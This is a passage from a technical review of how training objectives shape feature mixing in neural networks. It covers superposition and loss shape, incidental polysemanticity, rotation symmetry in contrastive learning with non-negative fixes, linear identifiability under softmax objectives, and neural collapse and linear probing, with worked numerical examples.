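The two designs also differ in how many features each neuron mixes. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, the features often divide into small groups, such as pairs that share one dimension, so with the right choice of axes each neuron would mix only a few features. In the quadratic network, all the features that share dimensions form one large group, and each neuron mixes many of them. One difference between the designs is that the quadratic network adds its neurons' outputs into a single number before computing the error, while the networks of Elhage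 and colleagues compute a separate error for each feature.

### The shape of the loss

Mixing depends on how a loss turns errors into a penalty, as well as on feature importance. Under squared error, one error of 1 gives a penalty of 1 and two errors of 0.7 give a total of 0.98, which is nearly the same. Under a fourth-power loss, the single error still gives 1, but the two smaller ones total only 0.48. A higher power should therefore favour representing every feature imperfectly over representing some well and dropping the rest.

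Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found this in a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rare features. When trained with squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the others. When the loss instead raised the error to a power between 2.5 and 8, the network spread the error almost evenly across the features, and the result held across ten random seeds. Under the fourth-power loss, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features. This is very direct evidence that changing only the loss can change how much neurons mix features, but the network has one layer and the features are artificial.

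Cross-entropy, by contrast, can favor a neuron that responds to several features even without superposition. An example from Bricken and colleagues illustrates its role in the experiment that allowed only one active neuron at a time. Four features, A to D, never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. The network has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. If it fires only on A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69.

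In this example, the cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the correct token minus the entropy of the neuron's on-off signal. The signal's entropy is highest, and the loss therefore lowest, when the neuron fires on half the inputs, regardless of which features make it fire. A neuron that responds to only one rare feature fires on far fewer than half, so making it respond to unrelated features as well lowers the loss.

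Squared error on the same four features is 0.5 for both arrangements. If A occurs on 34% of inputs and the others on 22% each, squared error is lower for the clean neuron (0.44 against 0.49), while cross-entropy is still lower for the mixed one (0.68 against 0.73). Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes of architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic as long as it trains on cross-entropy. The four-feature example leaves out what many neurons can do jointly, so it is better at explaining why their sparse models still mixed features than at predicting how much a normal model will mix them.

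### Mixing with room to spare

In the accounts so far, neurons mix features because there are too few neurons or because the loss rewards mixing. Even when neither is true, features can come to share a neuron by accident, and regularisation or noise can lock the sharing in. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity.

A network like that of Elhage and colleagues learns to represent each feature with a single neuron if it has at least as many neurons as features and its loss includes a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The reconstruction loss makes each of a feature's weights grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same fixed amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature has only one weight left, usually the one that started largest.

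Two features can, by chance, have their largest weights on the same neuron. With m neurons, the probability of this is 1/m for each pair of features, and n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and training pushes one of them off the neuron. If the signs differ, which happens half the time, the ReLU at the output removes the interference and training doesn't separate the features. The expected number of mixed neurons is therefore about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 mixed neurons if there are 256 neurons in total, and 4 if there are 4,096. Simulations over that range closely matched the estimate.

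The estimate assumes that no two features occur on the same input, so a shared neuron never causes an error. This assumption is a reasonable approximation for rare, unrelated features. In real data, however, some features occur together, and separating them can then lower the loss.

Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy models by penalising the absolute values of the hidden activations, but this raised the loss. Such a penalty discourages the model from storing less important features when it has few neurons, and a similar penalty can preserve accidental sharing when it has many.

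### What this implies for labels and for self-supervision

Suppose two networks with the same architecture are trained on the same pictures, one to predict each picture's label and the other to predict hidden parts of the picture. The label objective gives high importance to features that separate the classes and almost none to the rest, while predicting hidden parts gives some importance to nearly everything visible. These objectives resemble the narrow and broad columns of the table, respectively. The capacity account predicts that the label-trained network will drop more features and store more of the remaining ones without mixing them, while the other network will represent more features and mix more of them.

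The prediction depends on how many features fall in the range where sharing neurons is beneficial, and whether training is supervised or self-supervised is only a rough guide to that number. A classifier with tens of thousands of fine-grained classes may need nearly as many features as a self-supervised network. If a narrow objective needs fewer features than the network has neurons, superposition brings no benefit. A network whose neurons are clean because it has dropped most features is easier to interpret partly because it represents less.

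Next-token prediction should be among the broadest training objectives, because almost any fact can help to predict some token. Many of the relevant features are also very rare. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a person with a modest public profile, whose name probably makes up fewer than one in a million tokens.

According to the cross-entropy argument, label prediction and next-token prediction should both favour mixed neurons, because both use cross-entropy. An image model that predicts pixel values with squared error should have less of this pressure. But its objective is also broad, which pushes towards more mixing because the model has to fit more features into limited capacity. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

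Incidental mixing should also increase with the number of features that the objective makes worth learning. Doubling that number at a fixed width quadruples the expected number of shared neurons. Changing the regularisation or the noise should also affect incidental mixing, even when the main loss stays the same.

None of these accounts depends on labels themselves. With contrastive losses, rotation symmetry can also leave neurons mixed, even when no features overlap.

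### Tests in real models

The evidence from real networks is mostly about whether superposition happens, and much less about whether the objective controls it. Elhage and colleagues note that in InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. That fits the theory if the higher-level features in later layers are rarer. It also shows that training on labels doesn't prevent mixing. But all of InceptionV1's layers are trained on the same objective, so comparing them can't show how a different objective would affect mixing.

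Their other comparison is with the first neuron layer of transformer language models, where neurons are often extremely polysemantic. They suggest that this layer has to separate meanings of the same token, such as "die" in English and German, and that features for these meanings would be very rare. But a measure of polysemanticity could be counting shared words as mixed concepts here, the problem that Ait Hou and Hwa documented.

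Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this more quantitatively. When features overlap strongly in their toy model, the loss is inversely proportional to the network's width, and they fitted the same relation to open language models. Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis treats each token in the vocabulary as a feature and identifies the overlap only in the output layer. It doesn't measure the intermediate layers, where most interpretability work takes place.

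The best evidence on cross-entropy is still the model in which only one neuron is active at a time, but Bricken and colleagues do not report a matching language model trained with squared error. Lecomte and colleagues' mechanism for incidental mixing has appeared in trained models as well as in theory.

The experiments that vary the loss on fixed data use artificial features, and the observations on full-sized networks keep the objective fixed. A direct test of whether neurons mix features because the network has too few dimensions would train one architecture on the same data with a narrow and a broad objective, at several widths. That kind of mixing should largely disappear once there are more neurons than useful features, while chance mixing should decline only in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would help distinguish chance mixing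 from mixing caused by correlations in the data, because chance should pair different features each time, whereas correlations should favour some of the same pairs.

Counting polysemantic neurons by eye wouldn't be enough for such a test, because Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found coherent patterns in the examples that most strongly activate random directions about as often as in those for trained neurons.

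Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that a simplified SAE recovers overlapping features completely when they are extremely rare, but not in general. In one of their examples, feature 1 has its own dimension, and features 2 and 3 share another in opposite directions. The SAE recovers true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so feature 2, the strongest, looks weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 disappears. The proof leaves out the biases and sparsity penalty of a standard SAE, so the errors may differ in size in practice. Still, if a broad objective does lead to more sharing, an SAE could understate or miss some features as a result, and the features it does report could look as clean as those of a network with less mixing.

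## Why contrastive training leaves single neurons without a clear meaning

A network can have a separate dimension for every feature and still have neurons that each respond to several features. This happens when rotating the representation doesn't change the loss, a property called rotation symmetry. Contrastive losses are the clearest example.

InfoNCE is the usual name for the contrastive loss given earlier, which is low when matching pairs are more similar than mismatched ones. The network's outputs enter it only through these similarities. Let the similarity of two pictures x and x′ be f(x) · f(x′), the inner product of their output vectors. If a rotation R acts on every output, then

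Rf(x) · Rf(x′) = f(x)ᵀRᵀRf(x′) = f(x) · f(x′)

because RᵀR is the identity. Every inner product stays the same, and so does the loss. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, point out that the same argument covers any loss that depends only on similarities or distances between pairs, as long as nothing else constrains the outputs.

Suppose a network with two output neurons represents every cat as (1, 0) and every dog as (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one animal. Rotating the outputs by 45 degrees turns cats into (0.71, 0.71) and dogs into (−0.71, 0.71). The inner product is still 1 for two cats and 0 for a cat and a dog. If τ is 1 and the one mismatched picture shows the other animal, the loss is 0.31 both before and after the rotation. But both neurons now respond to both animals, and the second outputs 0.71 for either one, so its output alone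 doesn't distinguish cats from dogs.

The network can produce the rotated outputs if its last layer is linear, since multiplying that layer's weights by R rotates its outputs. The usual penalty on squared weights does not prevent this, because rotating the weights does not change the sum of their squares.

This shows that the rotated solutions are equally good, but training finds them equally often only if the starting weights and the optimiser also favour no particular axes. Plain gradient descent from normally distributed weights meets this condition in a linear last layer, so the orientation of that layer's output is random.

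### Removing the freedom with a ReLU

To fix this, Wang and colleagues apply a ReLU to the output so that no coordinate can be negative. In the example, rotating by any angle θ gives (cos θ, sin θ) for cats and (−sin θ, cos θ) for dogs, and at least one coordinate is negative unless θ is zero. In the 45-degree solution, the ReLU sets the negative coordinate to zero, so dogs become (0, 0.71). Their inner product with cats is then 0.5, and the average loss rises from 0.31 to 0.58. The two neurons can still swap roles, but that doesn't make either harder to interpret.

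The method is closely related to non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of non-negative numbers by a product of smaller non-negative tables, so the parts cannot cancel each other out. In 1999, Lee and Seung found that this constraint produced recognisable parts of faces.

For contrastive learning, imagine a table Ā with a row and a column for every possible crop. The entry for x and x′ is P(x, x′)/√(P(x)P(x′)), where P(x, x′) is the probability that the two crops appear as a matching pair. Let F be a matrix whose rows are √P(x) f(x). Expanding the square gives

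‖Ā − FFᵀ‖² = constant − 2E[f(x)·f(x₊)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

where x₊ is a crop that matches x and x⁻ is an unrelated one. The last two terms are the spectral contrastive loss, which rewards similarity within matching pairs and penalises it between unrelated crops. Training a network on this loss with non-negative outputs is therefore a way to factorise a table that is far too large to write down. The proof doesn't cover InfoNCE, which Wang and colleagues used in most of their experiments, but their smaller test of the spectral loss also produced sparser and more consistent outputs.

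### When the solution is unique

A representation is identifiable up to permutation and scaling if any two optimal solutions differ only in the order of the neurons and in a scale factor for each. Wang and colleagues prove this for the non-negative spectral loss under three conditions:

- Pictures belong to latent classes, which are hidden categories such as dog breeds, and the two members of a matching pair are independent draws from the same class.
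- The output has as many dimensions as there are latent classes.
- Every latent class has at least one picture that belongs to it alone.

The optimal output of the neuron for class c is then P(c | x)/√P(c), which is proportional to the probability that the picture belongs to the class.

Any other optimum must give the same table FFᵀ, so it must be a rotation or reflection T of this one. A picture that belongs only to class c has a single non-zero output, and T turns that output into a positive multiple of row c of T. Since outputs can't be negative, no row of T can have a negative entry. The rows are also perpendicular, so no two of these non-negative rows can be non-zero in the same column. Each row therefore has exactly one non-zero entry, and T only reorders the neurons.

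The third condition held only approximately in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, every test picture activated at least two dimensions, and 16 pictures activated exactly two.

The first condition allows latent classes as narrow as a single photograph, in which case the theorem gives each photograph its own neuron. The theorem links neurons to whatever groups the matching pairs define, and these need not be concepts that people would recognise. When Wang and colleagues instead matched pictures that shared a CIFAR-10 label, activity concentrated in about ten dimensions, one for each class.

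### What changed in trained networks

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 to compare SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, with a version that differed only in having a ReLU, which makes the outputs non-negative. In the non-negative version, about 90% of the output dimensions were zero for a given image, compared with almost none in the standard version. Part of this difference comes from the ReLU itself, which would set half the values to zero if they were spread evenly around zero.

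The disentanglement measure, SEPIN, estimates how much information a dimension carries about the picture that the other dimensions don't. These are the scores on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, multiplied by 100:

| Dimensions in the average | Standard | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 0.88 | 7.43 |
| Best 10 | 0.79 | 5.93 |
| Best 100 | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| All | 0.47 | 0.48 |

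The score of the best 100 dimensions rose more than fivefold, while the overall average barely moved. If that average covers all 2,048 output dimensions, the average for the rest must have fallen, from about 0.46 to 0.31. So the ReLU seems to have concentrated distinct information in a small share of the neurons rather than making neurons overall more distinct. SEPIN measures redundancy, not meaning, so a neuron that responded to both cats and tractors would score well if no other neuron carried the same information.

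Deleting dimensions gives more direct evidence that the axes matter. For the standard network, a linear classifier was 66.8% accurate with all 2,048 outputs and 66.2% accurate with a random 512, as one would expect if information is spread over every axis. For the non-negative network, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 64.3% with a random 512, but stayed at 68.9% with the 512 outputs that had the highest average activation.

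The constraint didn't reduce accuracy in the usual test either. Linear probing accuracy on ImageNet-100 went from 68.7% to 69.4%. However, that accuracy was measured on the main network, while the SEPIN scores were measured on the projector, a small network that SimCLR adds on top. The loss and the ReLU act on the projector's output. Developers normally discard the projector after training, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether neurons in the main network, which developers keep, became clearer.

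The gain was modest on dSprites, a set of simple artificial shapes whose true factors are known. A score of how well single dimensions match those factors rose from 0.037 to 0.065, where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the way SimCLR crops and distorts pictures may not suit this dataset.

Ordinary photographs also contain several things at once. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives the example of two pictures, one of a bird and one of a plane, both against a blue sky. Training pushes the "sky" dimension up when it matches two crops of the bird picture, but pushes it down when it contrasts the bird with the plane. The paper's method adds a gate that learns which dimensions to switch off for each picture. On ImageNet-100, a score for how consistently a dimension responds to one class rose from 1.00 with standard training to 14.93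 with the non-negative version and 36.14 with the gate. Linear-probe accuracy rose slightly, from 68.3% to 69.6% and 70.4%.

The score of 1.00 mainly reflects the lack of zeros in standard outputs, because with 100 equally common classes, any dimension active on every picture would score 1.00. The gain from gating also depended on the version of the gate, since a second version scored only 11.66. When a gate switches off "sky", the remaining dimensions become cleaner partly because the output represents less.

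### Labels do not remove the symmetry

In a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the score for class c is f(x)·w_c, where w_c is the weight vector for that class. Applying the same rotation to f(x) and every w_c leaves all the scores unchanged, so rotation symmetry gives no reason to expect clearer neurons from training on labels than from training on contrastive pairs.

There may still be a difference in practice, but it comes from the architecture. A ResNet classifier computes f(x) by averaging ReLU activations, so the values in f(x) can't be negative. SimCLR's projector usually ends in a linear layer, which can produce negative values. Comparing the two models at these outputs would partly mean comparing their last layers.

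Wang and colleagues also tried a non-negative cross-entropy, which applies a ReLU to both the outputs and the class weights. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet-100, it raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.6%. When both versions had a projector, it raised accuracy from 78.4% to 79.2%. They did not report interpretability scores for it.

Requiring only the outputs to be non-negative would not be enough to give each neuron a clear meaning. If cats are at (1, 0.5) and dogs at (0.5, 1), no coordinate is negative, but each neuron responds to both animals, and suitable class weights can undo the mixture. Cross-entropy leaves more freedom than a rotation, since at best it determines the underlying variables only up to a linear map.

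*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that a preference for low activity can remove the freedom that remains after minimizing cross-entropy. The proof assumes that the label generates non-negative latent variables with exponential distributions, that there are exactly as many neurons as latents, and that activations are non-negative with a fixed variance within each class. Under these assumptions, among the solutions with the lowest cross-entropy, the one with the smallest mean squared activation has one latent per neuron, up to permutation and scaling.

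A simple calculation shows why both constraints matter. Take two independent latents, each exponentially distributed with mean 1. A neuron that copies one of them has a variance of 1 and a mean square of 2. A neuron that adds them with weights of 0.71 also has a variance of 1, but its mean square is 3, so low activity favours the unmixed neuron. If negative values were allowed, a neuron could subtract one latent from the other with the same weights and have a mean square of only 1, so low activity would favour mixing.

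In simulations with ten random seeds, networks with a ReLU output slowly converged to one latent per neuron. They failed to when the latents were spread over a sphere or the output was linear, even though a linear readout could recover the latents almost perfectly in every case. Allowing negative latents also made the match between neurons and latents substantially worse. So a non-negative output helps when the data have a matching structure, but it's unclear how closely real data fit that structure. The condition on the number of neurons is also hard to check in a real network because nobody knows how many latents there are.

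### Where hidden neurons get their axes

The argument so far applies to output neurons. Inside a network, a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately usually breaks the rotational symmetry. For example, applying a ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Because the result depends on the axes, a hidden layer can't rotate freely. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives this as a reason why single neurons are more likely to be meaningful there.

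Contrastive networks do have selective hidden neurons. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained an AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on ImageNet without labels and looked for neurons that responded more strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to other pictures. In one late hidden layer, 35.7% of neurons had such a preference, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network, where the preferences were weaker and didn't carry over to a second set of pictures. Switching off the face neurons harmed the recognition of different objects than switching off the scene neurons did.

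The main network was trained with Barlow Twins, a loss that makes output dimensions independent rather than comparing pairs of pictures, so it isn't a clean test of the symmetry argument. But Prince and colleagues also found selective units with ordinary label training and with a second contrastive method, although the latter produced fewer units selective for bodies. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026), face and scene units from self-supervised networks reproduced most of the finer preferences of the matching brain regions. However, a preference for faces over other categories is a weaker property than responding to a single feature.

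If nonlinearities set the axes, networks with different objectives should share some of them. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report that axes were consistent across networks with different architectures and learning objectives. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether such axes are useful. They trained 180 image classifiers with an extra loss term that pushed one layer's neurons either towards or away from those of a reference network. The networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate, whichever layer the term acted on. The alignment measure also reflects the whole population of neurons, so the networks pushed away from the reference may have lost useful information along with the axes.

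### Preferred axes without a nonlinearity

The residual stream of a transformer has no coordinate-wise nonlinearity, so its axes could be arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that the axes are almost arbitrary. They ran 627 sentences through 12 language models, matched each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another, and measured the correlation on sentences held out from the matching. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The models' own axes scored higher than the random rotation for every pair of models, but the best rotation they could find scored far higher than either.

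This small preference is mostly learned. Between pairs of Pythia models that differed in their random seed, the advantage of the original axes over rotated ones averaged 0.003 before training and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest the Adam optimizer as one possible source.

Adam scales each weight's update separately, so its first step for a gradient of (3, 1) changes both weights by the same amount. If the axes were rotated so that one lay along the gradient, the first step would follow the gradient exactly. In an example from *Sliding Networks* (2026), the weights start with a normal distribution that looks the same from every direction. One Adam step of size η moves each weight by +η or −η, and the distribution along each axis becomes a mixture of two bell curves.

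In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), rotating a network's whole parameter space made Adam perform worse, and rotating each layer separately did less harm. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a variant of Adam that rotates the gradient, computes the step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. With this variant, the kurtosis of a language model's hidden states was close to 3, the value for a normal distribution, and performance did not suffer. This is good evidence that Adam can give some coordinates extreme values, but such a coordinate doesn't necessarily have a clear meaning.

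Even when trained with Adam, transformers can represent the same concepts along very different directions. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer language models with a version of Adam and inserted a fixed rotation into the residual stream. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the models reached the same quality. In two ordinary models with different seeds, the directions for the same concepts were about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be, even after Oskin aligned the models by their output directions.

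Oskin also picked a random basis before training and added a loss term that discouraged correlations between coordinates in that basis. The layers trained with this term ended up aligned with that basis, and downstream quality did not change. Developers may be able to choose a transformer's axes with little loss of quality, although uncorrelated coordinates can still mix features.

### Reading features from a rotated space

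An SAE can undo a rotation that makes single neurons unreadable. If every activation h becomes Rh, the SAE can rotate its encoder and decoder to match, without changing the strengths z of its dictionary entries or its reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty then selects directions whether or not they align with neurons. In the rotated example, a dictionary with one entry for cats and one for dogs describes each picture with a single entry of strength 1, for a penalty of 1. A dictionary with entries along the neuron axes would need two entries of strength 0.71 for each picture, for a penalty of 1.41.

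This works only if the features are sparse enough. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that activations determine a smallest possible set of features, even when the number of features is unknown and exceeds the number of dimensions. The proof's conditions include a limit on how many features each data point contains and a minimum average strength for each feature when present. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, dictionary learning recovered latents with an average correlation of about 0.86 when one was active at a time, and did much worse as more became active.

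Even if the data determine the features, an SAE may not find them. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, note that SAE training has spurious minima, which is consistent with the differences Paulo and Belrose found between seeds. As an alternative, they train small ReLU networks on CLIP's outputs with a contrastive loss, using a separate group of neurons for each broad category. Language models judged that a neuron's description fitted about 83% of the pictures that activated it most. But Tang and colleagues scored only neurons they had already selected for responding to similar pictures. Their method also needs category labels.

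## Which objectives make information readable by a linear probe

The training objective affects whether a network keeps a property and whether it stores that property in a form that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, can recover. Rotating a representation can mix several properties into every neuron without changing what a linear probe can recover.

### Why a softmax favours linear form

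Label prediction, next-token prediction and contrastive learning look like different tasks, but many versions of them compute probabilities in the same way:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the network's representation of the input, g(y) is a vector for each possible target, and the sum is over all candidate targets. g(y) is a class's weight vector in a classifier, a token's output vector in a language model, and the representation of a candidate match in contrastive learning. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) places supervised classifiers, a contrastive method for image patches, the masked language model BERT and the next-token model GPT-2 in this family.

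The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when one compares two targets, A and B:

log [p(A | x) / p(B | x)] = (g(A) − g(B)) · f(x)

The left side is the log-odds of A against B, and the right side is a weighted sum of the activations. For example, if g(A) − g(B) is (2, −1) and f(x) is (1.5, 0.5), the log-odds are 2.5, and A is about 12 times as likely as B. The network can transform the input in any way before this point, but it has to end with a representation from which a weighted sum gives the log-odds. A linear probe is therefore likely to be able to read a property that strongly shifts these odds. The formula gives no reason to expect the same of a property that has no effect on the targets.

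### Two optimal models agree up to a linear map

Suppose two networks of this kind, with representations f and f′ of the same width M, assign the same probability to every target on every input. Their log-odds must be equal too. Writing this down for M pairs of targets gives M linear equations:

L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x)

The columns of L and L′ are the differences between target vectors in each network. If both matrices are invertible, then f′(x) = A f(x) for a fixed matrix A, a result called linear identifiability. Any linear probe on one network therefore has an exact counterpart on the other, since w · f(x) = (A⁻ᵀw) · f′(x).

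The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least M + 1 targets. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. Among models trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ViT-B/16 with 768 dimensions meets it, but a ResNet-50 with 2,048 doesn't.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops this requirement and allows the two networks to have different widths. The linear relation then holds only for the part of each representation that affects the predictions. Its example is a probe for whether a text is in English, which should give the same answer as the model would if the text were followed by "Is the text written in English?" Under the paper's conditions, such a probe exists either for every model with the same next-token probabilities or for none of them. The paper doesn't explain why the probe should exist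 at all.

Linear identifiability also doesn't guarantee that single neurons keep their meaning across networks. Because A can be any invertible matrix, a neuron with one clear meaning in the first network may correspond to a mixture of hundreds in the second. A can also rescale directions. If it shrinks one to a hundredth of its size, the matching probe needs weights a hundred times larger, and a probe trained with a penalty on large weights may miss the property.

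The guarantee covers only the layer just before the softmax. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers were more linearly related to each other than their earlier layers were. In contrastive image models, the corresponding layer is often the end of the projector, which developers discard.

Real networks also never match each other's probabilities exactly, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a near match doesn't guarantee linearly related representations. They construct two networks that group the inputs into the same clusters but arrange the clusters differently around the origin. As the target vectors grow longer, both networks assign almost all their probability to the same answers and the difference between their probabilities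 tends to zero, but the representations don't change and no linear map relates them. Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar effect in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations.

### From agreement to the true variables

Two networks' representations could match even if both scramble the variables that produced the data. Ruling this out takes stronger assumptions. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each class has a central vector on a sphere, that the true variables of each example scatter evenly around its class vector, and that the class vectors are numerous and spread out. Under these assumptions, a network that minimises cross-entropy on the labels recovers the true variables up to a linear map.

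In simulations with five variables and 100 classes, a linear readout explained 99.8% of the variance in the true variables. With 20 variables, it explained 82.1%. When the examples of each class were much more tightly clustered, the figure for five variables fell to 65.5%, although the theorem still applied.

Reizinger and colleagues also ran the same simulations with a self-supervised objective that treats every training example as its own class. Linear readout was better with class labels in all but one setting. With ten variables, for example, it reached 97.2% with class labels and 93.0% with the self-supervised objective. So training on labels doesn't inherently make the underlying variables harder to read, at least when there are many classes and the variables affect which class is likely.

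A narrow output layer can also make information harder to read, even if the objective stays the same. Zhou and Klindt prove that if a network has at least as many output dimensions as there are independent directions relevant to the labels, the part of its representation that the classifier uses is linear in the true variables. If it has fewer, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In their simulation with eight such directions, a nonlinear encoder reached a lower loss than a linear one with two, four and six output dimensions, but not with eight or ten.

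### What label training throws away

Cross-entropy training keeps changing a classifier after it labels every training example correctly, because the loss still falls as the classifier's confidence grows. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this late phase in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, using three types of network on seven image datasets. The last-layer activations of each class gathered around their mean. The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre and equal angles from one another, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) for C classes. The classifier's weight vectors lined up with these means, and it came to assign each input to the class with the nearest mean.

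Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse and list better interpretability among its benefits. The last layer does become very easy to describe, but if all dog images map to one point, nothing in that layer distinguishes a fluffy dog from a smooth-haired one.

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, use fluffiness as their example of an attribute that the labels ignore. To see what happens to it, let y be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let s be 1 for a fluffy animal and −1 for a smooth one, with all four combinations equally common. The representation is (ay, bs), and the classifier computes the log-odds of "dog" as

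w₁ay + w₂bs

Suppose w₁a = 4. If w₂b = 1, fluffiness moves the answer towards the correct one for half the animals and away from it for the other half, and the average loss is 0.028. If w₂b = 0, the loss is 0.018. Training therefore favours a classifier that ignores fluffiness, which only requires w₂ = 0. The loss then doesn't depend on b, so the representation may or may not keep fluffiness.

A penalty on large weights or activations shrinks b, which makes fluffiness harder to read with a linear probe. If other details of the picture add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the second coordinate, the probe is 99.9% accurate at b = 0.3, 69% at b = 0.05 and no better than chance at b = 0.

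Xue and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear network trained with supervised contrastive learning, which gives similar representations to pictures that share a label. Some of the solutions with the lowest loss keep the ignored attribute readable on new examples, but the one with the smallest weights doesn't. They also trained a ResNet-18 with this loss on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, then tested linear probes on the 100 narrow classes. Probe accuracy rose for about 200 epochs and then fell to 26.1% by the end of training, while accuracy on the broad classes never dropped. A representation that contained only the broad class would allow at most 20%, since each broad class has five narrow ones. Adding an ordinary contrastive term, which trains the network to distinguish individual pictures as well, raised the final probe accuracy to 41.4%.

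### How far the collapse goes

Collapse happens mostly on training examples. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that the spread within classes shrank far more on training images than on new ones, where it never became negligible. Probes are normally scored on new examples, so they can often still recover some of the information that the labels ignore. But when Hui and colleagues trained networks on two broad classes and then fine-tuned them on the original narrow classes, checkpoints with more collapse ended up less accurate.

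Probing earlier layers can also recover information that the last layer has lost. In a small network that Hui and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, the last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first layer collapsed least. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) shows in a simplified model that earlier layers can hold narrow-class features that the final layer has lost. Comparing a label-trained model with another model only at their last layers may therefore exaggerate how much the label-trained model has discarded.

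Linear probes can sometimes read attributes that the training objective ignores, even from the last layers. Reizinger and colleagues trained networks to predict only the category of an object in artificial images, then fitted linear probes for other properties. In one dataset of three-dimensional scenes, the probe's estimate of object size had a correlation of 0.99 with the true value, compared with 0.21 for a probe on the raw pixels. For horizontal position in a dataset of flat shapes, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.92, so the network improved little on the pixels. They also found that linear probes on ImageNet models trained with labels could detect most of the human-annotated factors they tested, although some, such as unusual brightness, could also be read from the pixels or an untrained network.

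These results are compatible with those of Xue and colleagues because the architecture, the regularisation and the length of training, rather than the loss, determine what happens to attributes that the classifier ignores. Testing on new kinds of picture can also reveal lost information that a test on familiar ones misses. In an example from *LAVA* (2022), a transformer trained on ImageNet labels placed a clip-art wheel with pictures of the class "dome".

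*Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) reports that linear probes for a new task's classes are more accurate when those classes cluster more tightly in a frozen model's features, including in CLIP. But clustering hurts probes when the network clusters examples by one property and researchers want to read a different one.

Language models are further from full collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists two conditions for it that next-token prediction usually violates. Training must continue past zero error, which is impossible when the same context can have several continuations, and there can be at most one more class than dimensions. Linear identifiability needs at least one more class than dimensions, so the perfectly symmetric arrangement of full collapse and the identifiability theorem can both apply only when there is exactly one more.

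### Contrastive training has blind spots too

Contrastive training keeps whatever helps to match pairs, which need not be what people want to read. Xue and colleagues added a channel containing random bits to each CIFAR-100 picture and kept the bits the same in both members of a pair. The bits say nothing about the content, but they make matching easier. The resulting test accuracies, in per cent, were:

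| Training | 100 narrow classes | 20 broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 28.1 | 61.1 |
| Contrastive without labels | 34.1 | 52.3 |
| Both | 35.7 | 63.9 |

The supervised network did better on the classes it had labels for, while the unsupervised network did better on the finer classes. Doubling the unsupervised network's width raised its accuracy on the finer classes from 34.1% to 38.5%, so part of the apparent effect of the objective was due to too few dimensions.

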